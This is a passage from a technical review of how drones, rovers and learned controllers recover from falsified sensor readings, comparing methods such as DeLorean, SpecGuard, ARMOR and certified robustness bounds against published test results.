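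A recovery method must also keep the vehicle within its safety limits, not just prevent a crash. Dash and colleagues tested an earlier learned method on a simulated drone that was circling at 30 metres and required to stay above 25. When they falsified the gyroscope readings, the method prevented a crash, but the drone sank to 15 metres and stayed there, where it could have hit obstacles that the altitude limit was meant to keep it above.

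### Rebuilding the missing part of the state

Many recovery systems have two controllers. The ordinary one flies until a detector raises an alarm, and then a recovery controller takes over. The second controller needs an estimate of the state that doesn't depend on the false sensor, and *state reconstruction* provides it. In *DeLorean*, a system that Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) describe in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, it works as follows:

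1. During normal operation, the vehicle records its estimated states in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.
2. When the alarm sounds, it discards the current window, which may contain false data, and keeps the previous one.
3. A diagnosis step looks for state variables that have jumped by more than they do in normal flight, and disconnects the sensors behind them.
4. Starting from the last trusted state, a model of the vehicle's motion predicts the missing variables step by step, $\hat x_{t+1} = f(\hat x_t, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the command sent to the motors. The remaining sensors supply the other variables.

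If the GPS readings are false, for example, a vehicle using DeLorean predicts its horizontal position but still measures its tilt with the gyroscope. Earlier systems disconnected every sensor after an alarm, which discarded good data. In one test with false GPS and accelerometer readings, such a system took a drone up to 18 metres instead of 10 and landed it 15 metres from its destination. On a similar mission, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path.

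Dash and colleagues also compared the methods in simulation. The table shows the share of missions that succeeded, by number of sensor types attacked. PID-Piper is an earlier controller that corrects the commands with a learned model, without disconnecting any sensors.

| Sensor types attacked | PID-Piper | Disconnect every sensor | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
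| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

When one type of sensor was corrupted, DeLorean lengthened missions by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for the method that disconnects every sensor. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their drone example, where keeping the uncorrupted sensors worked slightly better than prediction alone.

In the last row, all five sensor types were disconnected and the vehicle had only its predictions, yet it still succeeded in 82% of missions. The test was lenient, because there were no obstacles and a mission counted as a success if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination. The attacks must also have been short enough for predictions to remain usable.

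### Why longer attacks are harder

Once the sensor is disconnected, nothing corrects the prediction, so its errors accumulate. Suppose a drone has lost its GPS and has no other measure of horizontal position or speed. If its speed estimate is wrong by $v_0$ at the start and the model misses a constant acceleration $a$, for example from wind, the position error after $t$ seconds is

$$e(t) = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

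With small illustrative values of 0.1 metres per second for $v_0$ and 0.02 metres per second squared for $a$, the position error is 2 metres after 10 seconds, 20 metres after 40 seconds and 42 metres after a minute. An uncorrupted speed sensor with a constant error of 0.1 metres per second would limit the position error to 4 metres after 40 seconds. A second, uncorrupted source of position would stop the error from growing.

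How long an attack lasts depends partly on the transmitter's range, which Dash and colleagues set at 200 metres. A drone that flies straight over the transmitter at 10 metres per second is in range for 40 seconds. A hovering drone stays in range, and an attacker could follow a moving one. In Andersson and Dán's tests with a pole on a cart, switching off suspect sensors outperformed prediction-based methods most clearly in long attacks.

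The prediction also has to cover some time before the alarm, because a slow attack may start well before it is detected. Dash and colleagues found that a slow GPS attack could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, and they made the window at least that long so that a single window would cover the attack up to its detection. But this works only if the attack starts when a window does. If the window and the detection delay are both 15 seconds, an attack that starts 5 seconds into one window triggers the alarm 5 seconds into the next. The last "trusted" state then comes from 10 seconds into the attack. Starting from the first state in the stored window would avoid this, but would require a longer prediction.

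In one test of DeLorean, a gradually growing error went undetected for 15 seconds and pushed the drone 3.28 metres off its path. DeLorean stored the corrupted states as trusted ones, but the drone still recovered because the stored error was small.

As printed, the diagnosis rule would miss a slow drift, however far it went, because it flags a sensor only if the estimate jumps by more than a limit in two comparisons, which together cover four time steps. For horizontal position on one of the test drones, that limit is 3.4 metres along one axis and 5.1 along the other. Dash and colleagues report that the drone recovered from the gradually growing error, but they don't say which sensors the diagnosis flagged in that test.

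### Mission rules as graded rewards

The ordinary controller may also react badly to a reconstructed state, so SpecGuard uses a learned recovery policy. Dash and colleagues took 12 rules from the autopilot programs PX4 and ArduPilot and wrote each by hand in *Signal Temporal Logic*, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. For example, a drone must stay more than 5 metres from obstacles, within 10 metres of its planned path and inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. The formula $G(d > 5)$ means that the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle must always exceed 5 metres.

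A reward of 1 for keeping a rule and 0 for breaking it doesn't tell the learner how close it came. SpecGuard grades the reward instead. If $b$ is the deviation from the path and $k$ sets the steepness, the rewards for the obstacle rule and the path rule are

$$\rho_1 = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{1+e^{-k(d-5)}} - 1 & d < 5 \\ 1 & d > 5 \end{cases} \qquad \rho_2 = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1+e^{k(b-10)}} & b < 10 \\ 0 & b > 10 \end{cases}$$

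The total reward is the sum over all the rules. With $k = 1$, a drone that is 4 metres from a wall and 8 metres off its path can raise $\rho_1$ from −0.46 to 1 by moving just over a metre away from the wall. If that leaves it 9 metres off its path, $\rho_2$ falls only from 0.88 to 0.73, so the total reward rises. It would rise even if the drone had to go beyond the 10-metre limit. The policy therefore learns to prioritise avoiding the obstacle when the two rules conflict.

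Dash and colleagues say that this grading lets the policy correct its course before a collision. As printed, though, $\rho_1$ stays at 1 at every distance above 5 metres and drops to 0 at the limit. The reward therefore doesn't fall as the drone approaches the limit, and the policy has to learn to turn early from the penalties that follow a violation. In 500 simulated attack-free missions per version, policies trained with all-or-nothing rewards broke rules in about 25% of cases, and those trained with graded rewards broke none.

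### Training against an attack agent

SpecGuard first learns with PPO to follow the rules without attacks. It then trains against an *attack agent*, a second policy that picks a sensor, the size of the error and how long the attack lasts. The attack agent earns rewards for disrupting the mission, staying undetected and striking at risky moments, such as near obstacles. As described, the game between them isn't zero-sum, although the paper calls it that, because the rewards for stealth and timing aren't losses to SpecGuard. The two policies train in turn until their average rewards level off, which shows that learning has slowed but doesn't rule out a stronger attacker.

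State reconstruction also runs during this training. GPS errors can reach 50 metres in any direction, and training on every combination of error, sensor and flight phase would take far too many examples. With reconstruction, the policy only has to learn to handle the much smaller error that remains. In ten test missions, the mean squared error in position was about a sixth of that from the autopilot's own sensor fusion.

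Dash and colleagues built two variants. One takes over only after an alarm and hands control back when the detector indicates that the attack has ended. The other flies the vehicle all the time. They tested both against *overt* attacks, which add a large error at once, and *stealthy* attacks, which add small errors that build up. Each attack was meant to make the vehicle break a rule, and did so whenever the vehicle had no protection.

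| | Takes over after an alarm | Flies all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Training until the reward levelled off | 10,000 steps, about 5 hours | 40,000 steps, about 20 hours |
| Rule violations, overt attacks | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Rule violations, stealthy attacks | 14.8% | 18.7% |

After an alarm, the variant that takes over also returned the vehicle to rule-abiding flight about three times as fast. It has less to learn because it never flies under normal conditions. Dash and colleagues used only this variant in the remaining tests.

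### What the simulated missions showed

The SpecGuard evaluation covers more than 18,000 simulated missions of one to five minutes, in ten environments that range from suburban streets to a factory. The comparison with earlier methods uses 1,200 missions per method under overt attacks and another 1,200 under stealthy ones. A recovery succeeds if the vehicle gets within 5 metres of its final waypoint without crashing or stalling. UnRocker, one of the earlier methods, uses a neural network to filter attack errors out of the sensor data.

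| Method | Recovered, overt | Violations, overt | Recovered, stealthy | Violations, stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 92.1% | 13.5% | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| DeLorean | about 46% | about 67% | 43% | 69.5% |
| UnRocker | about 46% | about 67% | 17% | 86% |

Under overt attacks, SpecGuard had no collisions even in the missions it failed, whereas 81% of the failed recoveries with DeLorean and UnRocker ended in a collision. SpecGuard failed by stopping too far from the target, which for a delivery drone would be much better than crashing. In two examples, the vehicle kept its distance from obstacles near the final waypoint and finished 7 and 8.2 metres from the target.

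Dash and colleagues also report that SpecGuard never broke the collision rule. However, after training only in suburbs, it did break the rule on keeping 5 metres from obstacles when it was near buildings. The two rules have exactly the same formula, so SpecGuard can't have broken one without breaking the other. Dash and colleagues probably scored the collision rule by actual collisions, in which case the vehicle sometimes came closer than 5 metres to an obstacle but didn't hit anything.

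The paper also reports violation rates of at most 3.33% for each of the six sensors, although the overall rate is 13.5%. The attacks were spread evenly over the sensors, so the six rates should average 13.5%, which is impossible if none exceeds 3.33%. The figures are consistent only if each is a percentage of all attacks rather than of the attacks on that sensor, but the paper doesn't state which it used. On that reading, about 20% of the attacks on a sensor with a figure of 3.33% led to violations. Attacks on the barometer caused no violations, because the GPS and the optical flow sensor, which tracks motion over the ground, together still gave the height.

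In its own paper, DeLorean succeeded in every simulated mission with one false sensor type, but here it succeeded in fewer than half. The new test had obstacles and mission rules, and it reduced the permitted error at the destination from 10 metres to 5. Recovery success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the course and the permitted error.

Neither of SpecGuard's main parts works well alone. State reconstruction with the ordinary controller, which is close to what DeLorean does, recovered 45.8% of missions. A learned policy trained without reconstruction broke rules in 67.9% of cases, five times as often as the full system. Andersson and Dán are more sceptical of separate recovery controllers, which they say can be too cautious and may not suit new attacks. They keep the ordinary controller but switch off suspect sensors, and they override its commands only to test whether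 a doubtful sensor is corrupted. That worked for their pole on a cart, where the sensors overlap and the remaining ones still gave a good estimate. A drone that has lost its only GPS receiver has to fly on a worse estimate, so the choice of controller matters more.

### Real vehicles, simulated attacks

Dash and colleagues also tested SpecGuard on a Tarot drone and an Aion rover. Each ran 20 missions, half under overt attacks and half under stealthy ones. The drone recovered in 90% of its missions and the rover in all of them, and neither crashed. In one test, the rover drove along a wall while its gyroscope gave false readings. It hit the wall after five seconds without SpecGuard, but kept driving straight when SpecGuard was running. SpecGuard added about 15% to the autopilot's processor load.

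These trials show that the trained policy runs on a small flight computer and can control a real machine, but they are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Eighteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%, and 20 out of 20 with any rate above about 83%. DeLorean was tested on four real vehicles and recovered every time from attacks on up to three sensor types, and in 80% of missions when all five were attacked.

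Both projects used real vehicles but simulated the attacks with software that added an error to the onboard sensor readings. For DeLorean, Dash and colleagues explain that they had no noise emitters or amplifiers. They took the sizes of the errors from sensor specifications and the range of the attack from earlier experiments with real signals. The SpecGuard paper cites the difficulty of injecting real signals and notes that earlier defences were tested the same way.

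A software error starts on command and changes only the chosen reading. But sound waves can disturb both gyroscopes and accelerometers, so a real acoustic attack aimed at one may also affect the other. East Texas A&M researchers included controlled spoofing in the drone flights they used to test detectors, but they did not measure recovery.

SpecGuard's threat model also allows only one false sensor at a time. Dash and colleagues argue that interfering with several sensors on a moving vehicle requires precise, simultaneous signals. Yet the DeLorean paper, from the same laboratory and year, treats attacks on several sensors as a serious threat and cites an experiment that falsified gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer readings together. In 600 simulated missions with simultaneous attacks on the GPS and gyroscope, SpecGuard broke rules in 24%.

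Dash and colleagues took the detector from PID-Piper and the diagnosis from DeLorean, and didn't measure the errors of either again because they considered both outside the scope of the work. Both ran during the missions, so the success rates already include the effect of any attacks they missed, but we can't tell which component caused a failure. In the 500 missions without attacks, the researchers set off the alarm on purpose and SpecGuard still broke no rules, so a needless takeover seems fairly safe. How often one would happen is less certain, because DeLorean's figure of 5% comes from one false alarm in 20 simulated flights in a moderate wind.

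### Recovery without an alarm

ARMOR, the drone controller with a teacher and a student network, does not need to detect an attack, diagnose it or switch controllers. In training, a PPO policy learns to fly using the teacher's summary of the vehicle's state and the attack. In flight, the student infers that summary from sensor history, and the same policy uses it without further training. Earlier work with privileged information trained a second policy for the student. ARMOR avoids this by sharing one policy, but the student has to imitate the teacher closely because the policy never adapts to the student's mistakes.

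The summary includes a variance as well as an estimate, so the policy can act differently when the estimate is uncertain. Dash and colleagues expect this to help with slow attacks and unfamiliar ones. They tested slow attacks that increased the GPS error steadily or in small steps. ARMOR completed 80.7% of flights without a crash. A controller trained against a learned adversary completed 63.2% and crashed in 18.4%, although it needed about twice as many training steps.

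The harder test is an attack on a sensor that was always honest in training. After training on GPS attacks alone, ARMOR had completed 60% of flights with a false gyroscope. The reverse test went somewhat better:

| Trained on gyroscope attacks only | False GPS | False GPS and accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR: completed | 70% | 55% |
| ARMOR: crashed | 5% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained: completed | 5% | 5% |
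| Adversarially trained: crashed | 70% | 80% |

Gyroscope errors in these tests oscillate while GPS errors drift, so ARMOR must have learned something more general than one pattern. It still protected the drone less well than when it was trained on all five kinds of attack, after which it completed 87% of flights with false GPS readings. ARMOR has flown only one simulated drone. Its results can't be compared with SpecGuard's because ARMOR was tested in a different simulator, on different missions and without mission rules.

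### Newer work on recovery

Drones can also recover their positions by using an outside reference instead of prediction. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* simulates a swarm in which some drones have a trustworthy position from another source. The swarm works out its shape from the distances between drones and uses the trusted positions to place that shape on the map. The false GPS positions drifted up to 3.6 metres from the true ones over 400 seconds, but the recovered positions stayed within about half a metre. The error doesn't grow with the length of the attack, which no method based on prediction alone can guarantee.

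*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) aims to guarantee safety under severe spoofing rather than achieve a high success rate, and reports tests in simulation and on a drone.

A vehicle may also need a safe place to go during recovery, and current systems rely on a list drawn up before the mission. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose that a language model with access to the drone's camera should pick the place instead. For example, it could choose an empty roof over a crowded one. They acknowledge that the model might pick a place that is unsafe or out of reach, and plan a separate check on its choices. The proposal is still a design and has no test results yet.

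Adding a recovery routine to an already trained policy can make it perform worse. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) studied simulated cars that get stuck, without any false sensor readings. When they added a routine that reversed the car out of trouble to a trained PPO policy, its reward fell in all three driving scenarios, because the policy had never learned to continue from where the routine left it. Training the policy with the routine in place solved much of the problem. This result doesn't apply directly to SpecGuard, which returns control to a conventional autopilot, but it would matter for a vehicle whose ordinary controller is also a learned policy.

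ARMOR and SpecGuard both assume that the motors receive the commands the controller sends. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated an attacker who changes the commands in the drone's memory after the policy has computed them. With one of four commands falsified, ARMOR completed only 50% of missions and crashed in 36%, compared with 40% completed by a controller with no defence. ASGARD uses the same teacher and student training but adds a small network that corrects the commands just before they reach the motors. It completed 95% of missions with one false command and 67% with all four false. Salehi and Pattabiraman did not test sensor attacks, so it is unknown how the drone would cope if its readings and commands were both false.

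## How well the defences hold against stronger and unfamiliar errors

Most of the figures for these defences come from attacks that researchers chose, so they give only an upper limit on the worst-case return. For one hardened Walker2d controller, that limit was 4,644, the return under the strongest of 2,328 attackers.

A *certificate* is a proof that performance stays above a stated value for every error within the perturbation budget, including errors nobody has tested. A certificate of 4,000 for the same controller would place its worst-case return between 4,000 and 4,644. The proof doesn't cover larger errors or errors that its assumptions exclude.

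A vehicle may also meet new kinds of errors, such as readings that arrive late or a false position during a gust. Neither an attack test nor a certificate for small shifts covers these. Researchers have to test each kind separately because success on one may not carry over to another, as ARMOR's results with unfamiliar sensors showed. No defence can help when the false data match the readings from a different state that needs a different action.

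### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a guarantee to a controller without retraining it. They developed the method further under the name CARRL in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). CARRL starts from a network that has learned, from uncorrupted readings, to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each of a few possible actions. In use, the controller receives a reading $\hat s$ that may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, so the true state lies somewhere within $\epsilon$ of it. CARRL computes a lower bound on the network's output over that whole range and picks the action with the highest bound:

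$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, Q_L(\hat s,a), \qquad Q_L(\hat s,a) \;\le\; \min_{|s-\hat s|\le\epsilon} Q(s,a)$$

As an invented example, take a drone whose altimeter reads 7 metres and may be wrong by up to 2 metres. The drone can descend or hold its height $h$, and a very small network values the two actions at

$$Q(\text{descend}) = 10 - 4\max(0,\,6-h), \qquad Q(\text{hold}) = 8$$

To bound these values, the algorithm passes the range of possible heights through the network layer by layer. For heights from 5 to 9 metres, $6-h$ lies between −3 and 1. The unit then replaces negative values with zero, as units in most neural networks do, which leaves a range from 0 to 1. The value of descending therefore lies between 6 and 10.

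| Action | Value at the reading | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Hold | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An ordinary policy would descend, because it values descending at 10 and holding at 8. CARRL compares worst-case values and holds, because holding is worth at least 8 while descending could be worth only 6. It also returns a limit on how much value this choice can give up. Here the limit is 2, because descending is worth at most 10.

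The defence makes the drone stop descending unnecessarily early, at a reading of 7.5 metres, when its altimeter is right. Without the defence, it would stop at 5.5 metres, where the two values are equal. But with the defence, it never chooses to descend from a true height below 5.5 metres as long as the error stays within 2 metres.

The bounds can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the network computed the value of holding as $7 + \max(0,h-4) - \max(0,h-5)$. This still equals 8 at every height from 5 to 9 metres. But the first maximum ranges from 1 to 5 and the second from 0 to 4, so an algorithm that treats them as independent gets a lower bound of $7+1-4=4$. The agent would then descend. CARRL uses linear approximations that preserve how both terms depend on the height, which gives the exact lower bound of 8 here. In a large network, the bounds usually remain somewhat loose.

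CARRL guarantees a lower bound on the network's estimate of the return, not on the return itself. If the network overrates an action, the bound may be too high. The network also learned its estimates from correct readings, so they don't account for attacks after the current step. An adversary who falsifies every reading can therefore push the return below the bound. WocaR-RL's second critic accounts for later attacks, but it learns its values from samples, so they aren't proven bounds either.

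### Certificates from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* can give a guarantee for a whole episode without analysing the inside of the network. The controller adds its own Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every reading before acting on it. A false reading then only shifts the centre of the noise distribution. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the policy receives almost the same distribution of inputs, so its behaviour can't change much.

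Kumar, Levine and Feizi used this idea to certify the total reward, as Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) recount in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. The budget limits the combined size of all the errors in an episode:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2} \;\le\; \epsilon$$

where $\delta_t$ is the error at step $t$. The adversary may decide during the episode how to spend this budget. Kumar and co-authors proved that, for the purpose of the bound, it is enough to consider an adversary that spends everything on one component of the first reading.

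The bound is simplest when each flight either succeeds or fails. Suppose the controller, with its added noise, succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it. In the least favourable case, it succeeds exactly when the noise in the direction of the attack stays below some limit. Shifting the reading by $\epsilon$ then leaves a success rate of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

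where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a controller that succeeds in 95% of flights without an attack, this gives:

| Total error over the episode | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| $0.5\,\sigma$ | 87% |
| $1\,\sigma$ | 74% |
| $2\,\sigma$ | 36% |
| $3\,\sigma$ | 9% |

Doubling the noise doubles the error that each row covers, but it also lowers the 95% because the controller has to fly on noisier readings. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* notes that the certificate applies to the smoothed policy, not the original one. An engineer who switches the noise off to get smoother flight therefore loses the guarantee.

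CROP, a method by another group, can certify single actions as well. It averages each action's value over the noise and measures how far the best action leads the second best. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the chosen action can't change for any error smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the limit is $0.42\,\sigma$. An unchanged action isn't necessarily a safe one, so CROP also bounds the total reward. One version estimates the bound from many noisy runs. Another searches through the action changes that the allowed errors could cause, which gives tighter bounds but can be slow. If the errors could switch the controller between two actions at each of 20 steps, there would be over a million sequences to consider.

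### How large the certified errors are

Li, Panda and Xiang extended these certificates in September 2026 to cover risk as well as the average return. They score a policy by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

where $G$ is the return and a negative $\beta$ penalises variation. For example, a policy that earns 10 in nine flights out of ten and nothing in the tenth has an average return of 9. With $\beta=-0.6$ it scores only 3.8, less than a policy that always earns 4.

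Certifying this score means finding its lowest value across a set of probability distributions over episodes that is large enough to include everything the attack could cause. This reduces to an optimisation over two numbers. The expected values come from simulated runs, with a safety margin that makes the bound hold with 99% confidence.

Li, Panda and Xiang trained policies with different values of $\beta$ for landing a simulated spacecraft, balancing a pole on a cart and deciding when to repair a machine. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bound, most clearly for large budgets. On the landing task, the bound rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Risk aversion helps in the repair task, for example, because the policy repairs the machine earlier, so it often makes the same decision even if the reading of wear is somewhat wrong, but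 a policy that is too cautious repairs a machine that is nearly new.

The certified budgets run from 0 to 1 and limit the total error over a whole episode, whereas the usual attack limit of 0.05 on Walker2d applies to each component at every step. Spread evenly over 500 steps, a total of 1 allows an error of 0.045 per step, or only 0.002 in a second version of the certificate that adds the sizes of the errors directly. An attacker who shifts all 17 of Walker2d's components by 0.05 for 1,000 steps produces a total error of about 6.5 under the first version. The tasks use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but persistent attacks of the usual size seem to lie well outside the certified range.

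The upper end of that range may also be uninformative. On the landing task, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a budget of 1 is 20 times the noise. In the second version of the certificate, the attack can change the probability of any set of episodes by at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)-1$. By an independent calculation, this limit is 38% for a budget of 0.05, 95% for 0.2 and practically 100% for 1. At a budget of 1, the bound therefore allows the attack to replace practically every normal episode with one of the policy's worst. This would explain why risk-averse training, which improves bad episodes, helped most at large budgets.

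The derivation also assumes that the adversary falsifies only the first reading. Kumar and co-authors' result suggests that the bound still holds when the errors are spread over the episode, but Li, Panda and Xiang don't prove this for their certificate. They plot the bounds without attacking the policies, so the difference between the guaranteed score and the score under a real attack is unknown.

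### Twenty algorithms on the same tests

Researchers usually test a hardened controller on the disturbance it was built for. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead tested 20 algorithms, 14 robust and six standard, on the same 220 disturbances in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. They trained each algorithm five times, froze the controllers and ran 20 episodes per setting. To make scores comparable across tasks, they rescaled them so that 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert or another strong reference.

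The disturbances come in four levels. On the walking robots, for instance, gravity, body shape and motor strength differ from normal by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. Both the robust and the standard methods did worse as the disturbances grew, and the robust methods' average lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

None of these 220 settings falsifies a sensor reading, however. They change the physics or the actions that reach the motors. Chen and colleagues included false observations only in smaller tests. One disturbed the camera images and joint readings of a controller for two robot arms. The table sets out the main test and the smaller ones on simpler robots:

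| Test | What changes | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| 220 settings, several tasks | Physics and executed actions | None |
| 44 settings, Hopper | One source at a time, including observations, actions, physics and delay | Random noise, and attacks with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 |
| Combined, Hopper | Physics, pushes, motor noise and delayed actions | None |
| Combined, Pusher (a robot arm) | Physics, control timing and sensor noise | Random noise only |

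Among *online* methods, which learn by interacting with a simulator, the version of ATLA with memory and an SA-Reg penalty did best in the 44-setting test against false observations, the error it was built for, and also against disturbed actions. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, was the best online method for changed physics and delayed actions. Among *offline* methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data, the best one depended on the source of error.

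Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target doesn't reliably predict where it is strongest. This is a fair warning against choosing a method by its label, but in the online results, one method built for false observations and another built for changed physics each performed best on the type of error it targeted. More surprisingly, a defence can also help with errors outside its target.

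ATLA's lead on false observations is weaker evidence than it looks. The two adversarial settings use smaller budgets than the 0.075 common for Hopper, and the attack searches for the reading that changes the action most, not the one that does the most harm over the episode. As described, the attack also requires a controller without memory. This version of ATLA has an LSTM, so it may have faced a weaker attack than the other methods did. ATLA also trained for longer, about 5 million steps compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, a difference Chen and colleagues kept because the original experiments had it.

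Part of the robust methods' lead over standard methods in the main test may also come from the stronger learning algorithm that some of them build on. The two families of online methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points over the algorithms they build on. Three offline methods that learn a model of the environment led the standard group by 9.8 points but beat their own base algorithm by only 2.5, which could be due to chance.

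Chen and colleagues then tested combined disturbances on the two methods they judged strongest: ATLA with memory and the penalty, and RORL, an offline method that smooths the policy around recorded states. Both fell below half of their nominal score. Changed physics lowered scores the most on both tasks. On Hopper, delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds, because a hopping robot that reacts late falls over. These results show that robustness to one disturbance does not reliably predict robustness to several at once. None of the combinations included adversarial readings, so the effect of, for example, a deliberately false position on a drone carrying an unexpected load remains untested here.

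A controller can also score highly while behaving unsafely. In a further test with changed physics, two controllers each opened a drawer in 99.6% of episodes. The one trained with domain randomisation exceeded the limit on strain in the robot's joints in every episode, while SPiDR, which penalises uncertain safety outcomes, stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

### Should every sensor get the same budget?

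*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* criticises the usual practice of setting the same maximum error for every component of the reading in every state, because components differ greatly in how much they matter. In one experiment, the researchers added a constant error of 0.4 to a single component of Hopper's reading. Adding it to the torso's angle did no harm (the return was 3,584, compared with 3,548 normally), but adding it to the torso's angular velocity cut the return to 415. The state matters too, because a robot about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing firmly.

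Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with camera images when they tested two robot arms that had to put a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the image by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

The proposed alternative, PD-NUUS, looks for the largest set of errors that keeps the loss of return within a tolerated amount. Each component gets its own error budget in each state, which is small where the policy's expected advantage changes quickly with that component and large where the policy hardly uses it. An exact solution would require knowing the consequences of every possible attack, so the method uses a local approximation and a penalty on attacks that change the policy's actions a lot.

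The researchers compared the two kinds of budget using four attack methods. For HalfCheetah, the table gives the largest loss in discounted return that any of the four caused:

| Training method | Return without attack | Loss, equal budget of 0.2 | Loss, uneven budgets with a tolerance of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 422 | 399 | 34 |
| SA-Reg | 349 | 12 | 22 |
| ATLA | 346 | 259 | 26 |
| WocaR-RL | 331 | 44 | 44 |

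The tolerance predicts the loss fairly well for all four controllers, whereas the same budget of 0.2 does almost no harm to one and ruins another. Across 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance, the largest loss found stayed within the tolerance in 77% of cases and within 125% of it in 85%. Some losses were far above the tolerance, however. For example, ATLA lost 128 on Hopper with a tolerance of 40.

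The tolerance can also miss later losses, because discounting makes a reward at step 500 count for less than 1% of its full value. For a walking robot, however, a fall late in the episode matters as much as an early one. Under one of the attacks on Hopper, the SA-Reg controller's discounted loss was within the tolerance of 40, yet its full return fell from 3,203 to 1,198.

There is a good case for keeping a fixed error budget as a simple standard alongside such methods. The table, which uses an equal budget for every controller, shows directly that SA-Reg withstands errors that defeat plain PPO. Uneven budgets remove most of this difference by design, because they give sturdier controllers larger errors. Readers would then have to compare the sizes of the budgets, which depend on a penalty setting that the researchers tuned separately for each controller (on Hopper, 0.0075 for ATLA and 0.25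 for SA-Reg). A fixed budget leaves less room for such choices and allows comparisons between studies.

The size of the error an attacker can cause, such as a 50-metre shift in GPS position, doesn't depend on what the controller can tolerate. PD-NUUS therefore can't replace a threat model, though it helps engineers find out which readings need protection. A common standard could still set a different error limit for each sensor, based on its specifications and on known attacks, as long as every controller faces the same limits.

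### Simulated driving with three filters

Attack tests can also mislead if the attacker ignores the defence. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) protected a simulated car on a motorway by filtering its readings before they reached the policy. The policy could change lane left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. They trained it on correct readings for 6,000 episodes, then kept it fixed.

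Each reading, a list of 25 numbers, goes through three filters in parallel. The first adds a little random noise to disrupt the attack's pattern. The second is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses the reading and reconstructs it using what it learned from 5,000 normal readings. The third uses principal component analysis to keep only the main directions in which normal readings vary. The car acts on the average of the three results.

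The attack, called the *fast gradient sign method*, shifts every number by the same amount in whichever direction raises the policy's loss. Mohan and colleagues ran 100 episodes per setting on an open motorway and in a merging task:

| | Motorway: reward | Motorway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.6 | 3% | 11.9 | 1% |
| Attack, no filter | 5.9 | 50% | 2.9 | 69% |
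| Attack, best single filter | 7.2 | 24% | 8.1 | 39% |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.4 | 9% | 11.5 | 2% |

The combination did far better than any single filter. This is surprising because it is a simple average, which can be closer to the truth than the best filter only if the filters' errors partly cancel. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the filters complement one another, but they don't measure how close the filtered readings come to the true ones, so this explanation is a guess.

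The experiment shows that filters needing little computation can stop a simple attack, but that attack targets the policy as if there were no filters. An attacker who knows about the filters could choose errors that survive the averaging. Mohan and colleagues leave to future work both stronger gradient attacks and attacks by someone without access to the network. They also don't test the filters on correct readings, so we can't tell whether the filters make normal driving worse. On the motorway, a collision rate of 9% would still be three times the normal rate.

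### A drone attack that passes the checks

Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, tested an attack that does take the detector into account. The simulated drone estimates its position and speed with a Kalman filter that combines satellite and inertial data. A policy trained with DDPG uses this estimate to steer the drone to a goal among moving obstacles, and a conventional controller carries out the policy's commands. The attack falsifies only the satellite position.

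Engineers often test the filter and the policy separately, checking whether the filter's residuals look normal and whether the policy flies well. Panda searched for attacks that did the most harm to the whole mission while rarely setting off a standard residual test. The drone completed about 98% of missions without an attack and 28% to 29% under the two attacks chosen for further study. The median collision rate rose from 2% to between 70% and 72% under these attacks. Three simpler attacks left 45%, 59% and 67% of missions successful.

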